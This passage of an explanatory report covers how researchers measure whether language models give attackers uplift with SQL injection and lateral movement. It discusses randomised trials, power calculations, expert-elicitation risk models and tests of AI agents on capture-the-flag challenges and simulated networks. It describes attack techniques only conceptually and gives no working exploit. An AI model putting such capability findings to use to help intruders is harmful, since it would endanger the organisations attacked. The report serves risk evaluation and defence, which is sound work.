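# Whether language models help attackers with SQL injection and lateral movement

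## SQL injection, lateral movement and the help attackers already have

In an SQL injection, an attacker enters text that an application mistakenly runs as part of a database command. This can expose the database or open a way into the network behind it. In lateral movement, an attacker who has compromised one machine moves to others in the same network. Both techniques are much older than language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude that write text and code on request.

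Those models can also explain security flaws and write attack code, so AI companies, governments and independent researchers have tried to find out how much the models help attackers. This help is usually called uplift, meaning the improvement in an attacker's results due to AI, compared with the same attacker without it. Most of the difficulty is in that comparison, because an attacker without AI still has search engines, tutorials, published attack code and free security tools, and uplift includes only what AI adds to those.

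### The two techniques in an ordinary intrusion

Security specialists describe an intrusion as an attack chain, the sequence of steps from first contact with a target to the attacker's goal. The defence company Lockheed Martin divides the chain into seven stages, and *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), uses the same division to study AI. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares the attack code (weaponization), gets it to the target (delivery) and uses a weakness to run it (exploitation). The attacker then gains a lasting foothold (installation), sets up a channel for remote control (command and control) and finally carries out the intended theft, sabotage or extortion. A defender who breaks the chain at any one stage may stop the attack.

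Suppose a criminal gang wants to encrypt a company's files and demand a ransom. The gang finds a flaw in the company's public website and takes over the server that runs it. That server holds little of value except an administrator's password, which also works on a file server. From the file server, the gang reaches the backups, and then it starts encrypting. Attackers who use SQL injection mostly use it near the start of an attack like this, and lateral movement makes up the middle. *Lifecycle of a ransomware attack*, from New Zealand's computer emergency response team (CERT NZ), pairs lateral movement with the search for more powerful accounts. In its account, the attacker looks for a path to higher privileges, then follows it by compromising credentials and using them on other devices.

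After a successful SQL injection, an attacker has little reason to move further into the network if the exposed application already holds the data they want. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p used SQL injection flaws in a file-transfer product made by Progress to steal the data that customers had stored there. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites a count by the security vendor Emsisoft of 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million people.

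Researchers who need finer categories than the seven stages use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE (2026) describes it as a knowledge base of tactics and techniques "grounded in real-world observations". A tactic is a goal, such as getting in or stealing data, and a technique is a way of reaching it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks.

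In that catalogue, lateral movement is a whole tactic with nine techniques under it, while SQL injection has no technique of its own. MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018), a technique under initial access, covers SQL injection along with flaws in remote-access devices, mail servers and much else. A count of attacks under that label therefore doesn't show how many were SQL injections. MITRE has since added two campaigns to the entry in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, but its short descriptions of them don't mention SQL injection.

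### How SQL injection works, and why it persists

Applications use SQL to send commands to most databases. When a visitor types a product name into a web shop's search box, for example, the shop's software uses that text to build an SQL command that retrieves matching items. If the software pastes the text in unchanged, nothing in the command marks which part came from the visitor. A visitor who enters fragments of SQL instead of a product name can then alter the command, and the database will run it with whatever rights the shop's software has.

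GCVE's public vulnerability database, in *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command ('SQL Injection')*, formally defines SQL injection as a flaw in which a product builds a command from outside input and fails to neutralise the parts that could change the command. The consequences depend on the database. In *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI list theft of sensitive information, tampering, deletion and loss of access.

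The remedy is to keep commands and data separate. In a parameterized query, the programmer writes the command in advance with marked gaps for values, and the software supplies the visitor's text separately. The database treats that text only as data, so a fragment of SQL typed into the search box is handled as a product name and matches nothing. MySQL, a widely used database, introduced prepared statements for this purpose in 2004. Some developers instead try to remove suspicious characters from the input, but CISA and the FBI call that approach brittle and hard to enforce at scale, and say attackers can frequently get around it.

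SQL injection is still common, although a fix has existed for twenty years. CISA and the FBI blame both inattentive developers and manufacturers who leave the safe method optional instead of building it into their programmers' tools. One careless query is enough to expose a whole product. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks SQL injection second, up from third the year before.

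MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) also reports that the number of vulnerability records tied to SQL injection rose by almost 1,000 in a year, in a dataset of 39,080 records. The rise could reflect changes in reporting rather than worse programming, because the total number of records also grew and the bodies that publish them supplied the underlying weakness for 67% of records, up from 53% in the previous dataset. The ranking lists only four SQL injection vulnerabilities that appear in CISA's catalogue of flaws with confirmed exploitation. Attackers are therefore known to have used only a small fraction of the recorded flaws, although the Cl0p thefts showed that a few can be enough to do serious damage.

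### How lateral movement works, and what stops it

The first machine an attacker controls is rarely the one they want. MITRE defines lateral movement as the techniques attackers use to enter and control remote systems on a network, and notes that they often have to explore the network first and then move through several systems and accounts to reach their target.

The techniques in MITRE's list most often rely on credentials. An employee may use one password on several machines. An administrator who once logged in to repair a laptop may have left behind something that still proves the administrator's identity to other machines, and in some systems a stolen scrambled form of a password works as well as the password. Other techniques exploit trust between machines. Many companies run software that can install programs on every computer they own, and whoever controls that software controls the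 computers. An attacker may also write to colleagues from a genuine internal account, or use a flaw in a service that only the internal network can reach. MITRE notes that using real credentials with the operating system's own administration tools can be stealthier than bringing in other software.

Network design determines how far an attacker can get. Grooten (2018), in *NCSC gives important advice on lateral movement*, wrote that organisations had become good at guarding the perimeter, but many networks still looked like open-plan offices on the inside. The usual answer is segmentation, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Network security fundamentals* as dividing a network into smaller ones and controlling the traffic between them. The centre also advises giving each user and system only the access their work requires.

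In a segmented network, a receptionist's computer might reach the mail server and the printer but have no route to the backups, so an attacker could not use a stolen backup password from that computer. CISA (2025) promotes microsegmentation, which divides the network into small groups of resources and lets defenders monitor each group more closely. The US Department of Defense advises defenders to assume the attacker is already inside, and therefore to limit, verify and monitor activity throughout the network. This approach is part of what specialists call zero trust, in which a machine gets no privileges for being on the internal network and the system checks each request for access.

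Monitoring can catch even an attacker who has the right password. If the receptionist's computer tries to log in to forty servers at three in the morning, that is suspicious whether or not the logins succeed. The NCSC asks organisations to keep the logs needed to spot such behaviour and to know what normal activity looks like. It gives no figures on how often segmentation or monitoring stops a real intruder, and bases its guidance on how these defences are designed to work. Even so, the guidance is relevant to judging AI tools, because moving through a segmented, monitored network demonstrates more ability than moving through an open, unmonitored one.

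### What attackers can use without AI

The largest kind of existing public resource is explanatory material such as tutorials, lecture videos, forum answers and textbooks, which anyone can find in seconds with a search engine. For lateral movement, this also includes the manuals that software companies write for administrators, because attackers often use administrators' tools.

Public records of known flaws are a second kind of help. GCVE links 28,971 vulnerabilities to SQL injection alone. These records exist so that defenders can fix their systems, but anyone can read them. Researchers or criminals have also released exploits for some flaws, which are working code that takes advantage of them. MITRE records that the hacking group APT28 has used a variety of public exploits and has also carried out SQL injection attacks.

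Attackers can also use free security tools, many of them written for penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their systems. MITRE lists two programs, Havij and sqlmap, that automate SQL injection. Learners can practise on deliberately vulnerable applications without harming anyone.

Much of what attackers have asked AI for overlaps with this material. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Their examples include questions about specific published vulnerabilities and requests for commands to manage Active Directory, the Microsoft system that keeps track of a company's users and computers. Documentation answers many such questions. An AI answer may still be quicker to get or easier for a beginner to follow, but a list of requests doesn't show whether it is.

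### Why the two techniques test AI help differently

SQL injection looks much the same from one vulnerable website to the next, and few attacks have been written about more. Language models can therefore be expected to explain it well, so a good explanation is weak evidence of uplift. A successful attack on a simple flaw is also weak evidence, because a free program could do the same. AI could help more when the automated tool fails and someone has to reason from the application's odd responses, or when a beginner does not know which tool to choose or what its output means.

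Lateral movement has its own literature and tools, and networks built from the same commercial products share many weaknesses. But an attacker can't look up which password works on which machine in a particular company and has to discover it during the attack. Each discovery changes what is worth trying next, and a wrong guess may set off an alarm. Help with this step therefore depends less on recalling a known technique than on interpreting what the attacker finds and choosing among several routes, and public resources help least with those tasks.

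Lateral movement is also harder to study than SQL injection, because testing it takes several machines with plausible accounts and connections between them, while testing SQL injection takes only one flawed web application. More broadly, Rodriguez and colleagues found that tests of AI had concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and had often overlooked other stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance, evading defences and keeping a foothold, all of which an attacker moving through a network needs.

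### Chatbots, agents and test environments

How much a model can do also depends on what it is connected to. A chatbot answers in text, and a person has to act on the answer. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands and react to the results. The same model can serve as either.

Agents help much more than chatbots with lateral movement. Someone working with a chatbot has to repeatedly notice what matters on a compromised machine, describe it, carry out the suggestion and report the result. A beginner may fail at any step even if every answer is correct. An agent does these steps itself. The difference is smaller for a simple SQL injection, because existing tools already send requests and react to the replies without a person.

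The distinction affects what a study can show. An experiment in which people use a chatbot measures how well those people do, while a test of an agent working alone measures the software. The agent test doesn't show how much better a given attacker would do by using the software, which requires comparing the same attacker's results with and without AI.

Most tests of agents take place in one of two settings. One is the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, in which the participant attacks a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string, the "flag". Scoring is easy because the flag is either found or not. The format suits SQL injection because the flag can be placed in a database that only a successful attack will open. However, solutions to public challenges circulate online, so a model may have been trained on them.

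Rodriguez and colleagues avoided this by using 50 unpublished challenges from the company Pattern Labs. Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, a Google model long since replaced by newer ones, solved 11 of them (22%). A CTF score means little without the difficulty of the tasks, and here the success rate fell steeply as difficulty rose. The model solved the 2 most trivial challenges and 4 of the 8 easy ones, but only 4 of 28 at medium difficulty and 1 of 12 hard ones.

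A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines for testing multi-step attacks. It is well suited to testing lateral movement because an agent has to find the machines, work out how they are connected and carry information from one to the next. Ranges vary widely in how closely they resemble a company's network, because the designer decides how many machines there are, which weaknesses they contain, whether ordinary users are active on them, and whether anyone is watching for the intruder.

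## How uplift is measured against public resources

Researchers can't observe how the same attacker would do on the same challenge both with and without AI, because someone who has solved it once already knows the solution. So they estimate the missing result from other people's attempts, the same person's attempt at a different task, or another AI system's attempt. The measured uplift depends on which of these they use and how they express the difference between the two results.

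### Expressing the difference

The simplest measure is the difference in completion rates. If p₁ is the share of people who complete an attack with AI and p₀ the share who complete it without, then

uplift = p₁ − p₀

With rates of 48% and 30%, uplift is 18 percentage points. Some researchers instead report the ratio of the two rates, which is 1.6 here. The two measures can give very different impressions when success is rare. For example, a rise from 1% to 3% is only 2 points, but it triples the success rate.

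Researchers usually measure speed as a ratio too, dividing the time a task takes without AI by the time it takes with AI. Someone who needs six hours without a chatbot and four with one is 1.5 times as fast with it. They can also count how many steps of the attack chain each person completes, which is useful when almost nobody reaches the end.

Any of these measures can show no improvement, or a loss. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that *uplift* is an awkward word because it implies a gain before anyone has measured one.

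Studies that use different measures are hard to compare. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies of AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One gives ratios of 2.53 and 1.70 for two Claude models, and another gives a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy among 57 novices. For a third, the main finding listed is that uplift was not significant (p = 0.64). These results can't be converted to a common scale without the underlying completion rates.

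### Choosing the comparison

Suppose 48% of novices complete an attack with a new model, web search and standard security tools. The invented rates below show how similar novices might do without the new model.

| What novices have without the new model | Completion rate | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 10% | 38 points |
| Web search | 22% | 26 points |
| Web search and standard security tools | 30% | 18 points |
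| An older or openly available model, with search and tools | 42% | 6 points |

The first row isn't a realistic comparison, since every attacker has a search engine, and it also counts whatever the search and tools contribute as part of the new model's effect. The second is fairer but can still overstate the model's contribution, especially for SQL injection, where the model may only be replacing a free program. The third row comes closest to measuring uplift over the public resources that existed before language models.

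The last row is relevant to a company deciding whether to release a model when attackers can already use an earlier one. It matters most if the earlier model is open, meaning anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run it without the developer's supervision. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes this kind of comparison across seven models from an eighteen-month period. One of its tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Such a comparison shows how fast the models are improving, but it doesn't measure how much they help a person.

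Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a large total gain. If five successive releases each add 6 points, each gain looks minor, although together they add 30. An expert cited in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) called this the "boiling frog" problem. The paper draws on interviews with 16 researchers who had run or were running trials of AI help. It distinguishes the control condition, which is the comparison group within one study, from the baseline, which is the reference point for comparing results across studies or over time. A trial can have a sound control group even if the baseline that matters for policy has moved.

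A control group without AI is also getting harder to arrange. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and participants can open a chatbot at home after the day's session. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, describes limiting the control group to "2023 level online resources" as one workaround. In a biology trial, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the control group still reported using them occasionally (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

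Leaks of this kind usually make uplift look smaller. In the invented example, if a quarter of the control group secretly used the new model and did as well as the group given it, the control rate would rise from 30% to 34.5% and the measured uplift would fall from 18 points to 13.5. Excluding the people who cheated doesn't necessarily correct the result, because they may be the ones who were struggling. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommends that the main analysis keep everyone in their randomly assigned group, with a separate check on who followed the rules.

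### Marginal risk

Much of the case for comparing AI with existing resources comes from a dispute over open models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. A model that only repeats biological information already on Wikipedia, for example, duplicates an existing risk.

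Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence of what the models add to that risk. The last two steps are to ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, and to state the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They consider those six insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but don't call them wrong.

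They also analyzed one cybersecurity case, the automated search for software flaws, and judged the marginal risk low. Attackers had long had free programs for this, and defenders could run the same searches on their own systems first. That judgement was based on the open models of early 2024, so it is weak evidence about current ones, but their warning against lumping cyber threats together still applies. They treat malware as a separate question from finding flaws, and by the same reasoning, a low marginal risk for SQL injection would not imply a low one for lateral movement.

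Marginal risk is broader than uplift because it also depends on defences and the number of attackers. A model might double novices' success against a practice website yet add no SQL injection risk for a company whose programmers use parameterized queries everywhere. Another might barely improve each attacker's chances but lead thousands more people to try.

According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models. The framework also warns that a comparison made on release day can go out of date, because users can train an open model further and weaken its safeguards.

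### What each design can attribute to the AI

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to a group with AI or to a control group. Skill, experience and motivation then differ between the groups only by luck, so a large enough gap in their results is hard to explain by anything except access to AI. Hong and colleagues did this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Both groups had the internet for eight weeks, one also had leading AI models, and the staff assessing the samples didn't know which group each came from. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues used the same basic design at the research organisation RAND, with 157 participants and a set of hacking challenges (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026).

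Even a good randomised trial measures the effect of *access* to AI, which isn't quite the same as the model's ability. Participants know whether they have a chatbot, and those who expect it to help may try harder. In a study of attackers, this extra effort arguably belongs in the estimate, since real attackers also know what they are using. Practice also matters, according to an expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed, who expected little uplift among people who had never used AI but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning.

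The model can also change during a study. Another expert, working on a cybersecurity trial, noticed the same publicly available model refusing more requests than before. If the developer updates a model halfway through a three-month trial, the result is an average over two versions.

Another design tests the same people before and after they get AI. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) gave 62 employees of Meta, which makes the Llama models, an hour on one hacking challenge with a search engine. The employees then had an hour on a second challenge, when they could also use Llama 3 405B. Security tools were available in both hours. Differences in skill matter less when each person is compared with themselves, so researchers can learn more from the same number of volunteers.

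The weakness is that the volunteers always used the AI second. By then they had warmed up and might reuse what they had just learned, which would make the AI look better than it was. They might also have been tired or short of time, which would make it look worse. Wan and colleagues randomised which challenge each person got first, which should roughly cancel out any difference in difficulty between the two challenges, but not the effect of going second. Giving half the volunteers the AI in the first hour would have helped to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of order, although those volunteers might then have carried over what the AI taught them.

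The third design compares AI working alone with a human baseline. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on the challenges from RAND's trial, and the agents solved all of them. This shows that the agents can do the tasks, but the gap between them and the human participants is harder to attribute to any one cause, because the agents used newer models than the participants had and also ran commands themselves.

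Treating that result as evidence of uplift for novices also requires assuming that a novice could install the agent, state the task and restart it when it hangs, as the researchers did. This is plausible for a tool that needs so little direction, but would not hold for a system that needs an expert to steer it. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) argues more generally that tests of AI in isolation reveal little about what people and AI can do together.

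### When few people finish

Average times are misleading if they include only the people who finished. In a hypothetical study with two groups of 100, 5 strong participants in the control group finish, in three hours each. In the AI group, 5 equally strong participants finish in two hours each, and 10 weaker ones, who would have failed on their own, finish in seven. AI made nobody worse off and tripled the number who succeeded, but the average time among finishers is about 5.3 hours with AI and 3 hours without it, so AI appears to have slowed people down.

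The opposite error occurs if AI confuses the slower participants so badly that they give up. Only the fast ones then remain in the average, so AI appears to save time. Randomisation doesn't prevent either error, because it doesn't ensure that the participants who finish are comparable across groups. In RAND's trial, novices who finished were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this result wasn't statistically significant and describes only the finishers.

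A better method includes everyone. Researchers record a person who hasn't finished after eight hours as "still unfinished at eight hours", then compare the share of each group that has finished at each point in time. Hong and colleagues used this method and found that the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average.

They also split four of their laboratory tasks into smaller steps. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, even though its completion rate for the main sequence of tasks was no higher. Counting steps can therefore reveal help that a pass-or-fail score misses. But steps aren't equally valuable, and an attacker who gets from the first step to the third and then stops has learned something without stealing anything.

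### Why "not significant" does not mean "no uplift"

Suppose a trial has 39 people in each group, and 30% complete an attack without AI while 48% complete it with AI. That 18-point gap is about seven people. These numbers are invented, but the gap was also 18 points for novices on the easiest attack chain in RAND's trial.

The standard error estimates how much the difference would vary by luck if researchers repeated the trial with new participants:

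√[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.52) / 39] ≈ 0.11, or 11 points

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, which gives roughly −3 to +39 points. If researchers ran many such trials, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. This interval includes zero, so by convention the result is not statistically significant. The data are consistent with effects ranging from a slight hindrance to a rise in the completion rate from 30% to 69%, and the best single estimate is still an increase of 18 points.

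A trial this small was never likely to settle the matter. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will give a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. If the true rates were 30% and 48%, a trial with 39 people per group would have a power of about 38%, so it would miss the effect about six times in ten. The number needed in each group for 80% power is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.52) / 0.18² ≈ 112

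Smaller effects need far larger trials. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would take almost 1,400 people per group. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends a stricter significance threshold for new claims about AI, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, which would raise the required sample from 112 to about 189.

Small trials can also overstate uplift. With 39 people per group, a difference must exceed about 21 points to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 18 points, every significant result in AI's favour will be an overestimate, and readers who see only the significant results will think AI helps more than it does.

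A carefully planned trial can still be too small. Hong and colleagues recruited about 75 people per group, assuming that 19% would complete the main sequence without AI and 40% with it. Only five people (6.6%) completed it without AI and four (5.2%) with it. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is too wide to show whether AI helped or hurt. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an upper limit of about 2.6. This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect in the setting they tested, but not against a modest one.

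### What size of effect should count

A statistically significant effect can be too small to matter. With enough participants, a trial could detect an uplift of half a point. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers decide, before they analyse the data, what size of effect would matter in practice, so that nobody can choose the threshold to suit the result.

For cyberattacks, the threshold should depend on how many people are attacking and which step of the attack the model helps with. A five-point rise in the success rate would mean 500 more successful intrusions if attackers made 10,000 attempts, but perhaps none if only a few groups tried. If an attacker gets in by SQL injection 80% of the time and then moves through the network in 10% of those cases, the whole attack succeeds 8% of the time. Ten more points on the SQL injection step raise that to 9%, while ten more points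 on lateral movement raise it to 16%. Aguirre and colleagues therefore advise measuring the bottleneck tasks, where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

Some researchers would drop significance testing. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small pilot, argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people do, because regulators and designers rarely face a single go-or-stop decision. Its volunteers, for instance, got confused when the AI invented details about the laboratory equipment. Small studies can supply observations like that, which can explain why a model did or didn't help. But they can't show whether uplift is nearer 5 points or 30, and a company deciding whether a model is safe to release needs at least a rough estimate.

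A company that wants to claim its model adds little has to show that even the upper end of the plausible range is small. If it sets the limit at 10 percentage points, the upper end must be below 10, but in the worked example it is 39. With a 30% success rate in the control group, a trial would need about 330 people per group for an 80% chance of meeting that standard, even if the model added nothing.

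## Expert estimates of where AI helps in an attack

Asking experts costs less than running a large trial. Experts can also consider any kind of attacker, including ransomware gangs and spy agencies, which researchers cannot recruit for a trial. The experts divide an attack into steps, judge how hard each step is without AI, and estimate how much a model would help with it.

### Early estimates by phase

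In 2023 the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, worked with the security company Trail of Bits to assess whether language models made cyberattacks easier for novices. According to the AI Safety Institute (2024), specialists at Trail of Bits split each stage of an attack into tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities or getting data out of a network. They then scored the models on each task against expert performance.

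The institute concluded that the models of the time might help novices with a limited number of tasks and let them work faster. The scores don't measure how much a model would help novices, because they came from experts' judgement and nobody tested novices without a model. A model can fall well short of an expert and still help a novice. The institute gave no separate results for SQL injection or lateral movement. Its published example was a fake social media persona, which has more to do with disinformation than with breaking into networks.

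The institute also compared models with web search, in research that covered cyberattacks and other kinds of misuse. The two often gave users much the same information. The models sometimes gave it faster, and in some cases could coach users through a problem, which might help more than search. But they were wrong often enough that they might leave a novice worse off.

In *Hacking with AI*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Hamin and Scott (2024) estimated how much AI helps attackers in each phase of an attack. They asked whether AI made skilled attackers better and whether it let less skilled people attempt more. The UK's NCSC had published its own ratings a few weeks earlier, without explaining its reasoning in detail. The table shows both sets of ratings, with the NCSC's taken from Hamin and Scott's report.

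| Source and type of attacker | Software flaws | Lateral movement |
|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Scott, skilled | No help yet | No help |
| Hamin and Scott, less skilled | No help with finding flaws, modest help with simple exploits | Perhaps some, limited by unreliable answers |
| NCSC, skilled | "Realistic possibility of uplift" | Minimal help |
| NCSC, less skilled | Moderate help | No help |

SQL injection falls in the column on software flaws. Hamin and Scott cite a researcher who got ChatGPT to write exploits for several kinds of flaw, including SQL injection, and they thought novices could get similar help attacking carelessly written web forms. For lateral movement, they found few public accounts of anyone trying AI and doubted that it would improve on existing tools. They gave a single rating to lateral movement and gaining higher privileges on a machine.

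The NCSC expected AI to help skilled attackers a little with lateral movement and other attackers not at all, while Hamin and Scott expected the reverse. They based their view partly on a week-long experiment in June 2023 in which four people, three of whom had never written code, played hacking games using either ChatGPT or web search.

The players found ChatGPT much faster than search for basic commands, such as those for finding a file on a server. It helped less once they had to reach other servers with credentials they had found, the closest the games came to lateral movement. One player spent more than an hour following a wrong answer. Four people are too few to estimate uplift, but the experiment suggests why Hamin and Scott thought unreliable answers would limit the help novices got.

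These ratings describe the models of 2023, and models have improved a great deal since. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the best models of 2023 at the level of an apprentice with less than a year's experience. By 2025, models had begun to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience. Hamin and Scott thought a substantial improvement in the skills relevant to lateral movement was unlikely but would be serious if it happened. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, has since completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The low ratings from early 2024 are therefore weak evidence about how much current models help with lateral movement.

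### Looking for the expensive steps

Rodriguez and colleagues ask how much a model reduces the resources an attacker needs, rather than what the model can do. They argue that the main danger is that AI could sharply reduce the time, money or expertise needed for steps that used to take a lot of them. A high score on a hacking test doesn't show this, because the model may be good at something that already took few resources.

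The researchers started by choosing seven types of attack that were common, did serious harm and seemed likely to benefit from AI. They compare this set to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. The seven include SQL injection, phishing, malware and attacks that overwhelm a website with traffic.

They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest for attackers and where defenders have the best chance of stopping them. They used detailed timelines of real breaches from the security company Mandiant and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in past attacks. The next step was to test AI on the bottlenecks, measuring how much time it saves, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user needs and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets.

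An AI system can perform equally well on two steps of an attack but help the attacker much more with the longer one. As an invented example, suppose an attack takes 100 hours, with 5 spent on an SQL injection and 60 on exploring the network and moving through it. An AI system that halves the time for the SQL injection saves 2.5 hours, while halving the time for the network steps saves 30.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on their 50 challenges and concluded that the AI of 2025 mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

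The framework is less informative about lateral movement than about SQL injection because lateral movement is not among its seven attack types or seven stages. Requests for help with it fall under several headings. For example, Rodriguez and colleagues list an attempt to get into a mail server with a stolen password hash under exploitation, and a request for help locating administrators' machines under command and control. An estimate for either stage would combine lateral movement with other activities.

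Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk*, also argue for including economic measures in tests of AI. They tested leading models as assistants on realistic cybersecurity tasks and found that the models usually complied with requests but were only moderately accurate. They rated the risk from this use as moderate because its practical advantages for attackers and its potential for harm were limited.

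### Nine models of whole attacks

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on these judgements is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they estimated the yearly damage with and without AI as

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

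Suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 8% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $80 million a year. It would rise to $100 million if AI raised the success rate to 10%, or if AI attracted 25 more gangs and the success rate stayed at 8%. A trial that measures only the success rate would miss the second effect.

Murray and colleagues began with the seven attack types of Rodriguez and colleagues, but found that some described only one step of an attack, so they have no separate model for SQL injection. Their closest model is of a ransomware attack in which a fairly capable criminal group breaks into a small company through a public-facing application, steals its data and encrypts its files. SQL injection is one possible way into such an application.

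Murray and colleagues broke an attack's chance of success into steps based on MITRE ATT&CK tactics, including a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. They used historical data for the rates without AI and had a specialist review each model. They then asked experts how the numbers would change if attackers had AI that could solve test tasks up to a given difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities. The researchers compared the baseline with the best AI of October 2025 and with a hypothetical system that could solve every task.

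Murray and colleagues collected the human estimates using a version of the Delphi method, in which experts estimate separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. For each number, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Each expert had to give 50 such estimates for the ransomware model alone. Murray and colleagues invited 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part.

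The nine specialists covered only the ransomware attack on a small company because this took so much work. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts with different backgrounds. One human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. Murray and colleagues then calculated the overall risk many times, each time drawing random values from one expert's ranges, to see how uncertainty about each step affected the total.

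### The arithmetic of a chain

If every step of an attack has to succeed, the attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. In this invented example, an attacker has to get in, move to another machine and steal data.

| | Entry | Movement | Theft | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| With perfect help at entry | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
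| With perfect help at movement | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

Entry already works 80% of the time for this attacker, so even a flawless SQL injection assistant could make the attack at most 1.25 times as likely to succeed. Perfect help with lateral movement would make it five times as likely.

A novice may face a different bottleneck. If their chance of getting in is only 0.05 and the other chances are the same, the whole attack succeeds 0.5% of the time. Perfect help with entry raises that to 10%, while perfect help with movement raises it to only 2.5%. Because the bottleneck depends on the attacker as well as the kind of attack, it makes sense to estimate uplift separately for skilled and unskilled attackers, as Hamin and Scott did.

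In practice, AI's help is rarely perfect and may affect several steps at once. Suppose AI raises the chance of entry from 0.8 to 0.9 and of lateral movement from 0.2 to 0.3, and leaves the other steps unchanged. Both chances rise by ten percentage points, but entry becomes 1.125 times as likely and movement 1.5 times. Multiplied together, these ratios make the whole attack about 1.7 times as likely to succeed (0.135 instead of 0.08). To divide the credit between the two steps, Murray and colleagues take the logarithm of each ratio, which turns the multiplication into addition. Movement then gets about 77% of the credit and entry 23%.

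With this method, the five tactics that most influenced the chance of success were execution (running the attacker's code), impact (doing the intended damage), initial access, lateral movement and privilege escalation. The executive summary lists only the first three as getting the most help from AI, so the case for putting lateral movement in the top group is weaker. The pattern also varied between models. Initial access was among the most important tactics in many of them, but in some its estimated chance of success fell with AI.

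These rankings don't measure how much AI helps attackers. In the example, if AI had raised the chance of entry only from 0.80 to 0.81 and of movement only from 0.20 to 0.21, most of the increase would still be attributed to movement, even though the whole attack would succeed only 8.5% of the time. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

### When steps depend on each other

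Multiplying average success rates assumes that the steps are independent, so that getting into a network doesn't change the odds of being able to move through it. But a company that leaves its website open to SQL injection may well have neglected its internal network too.

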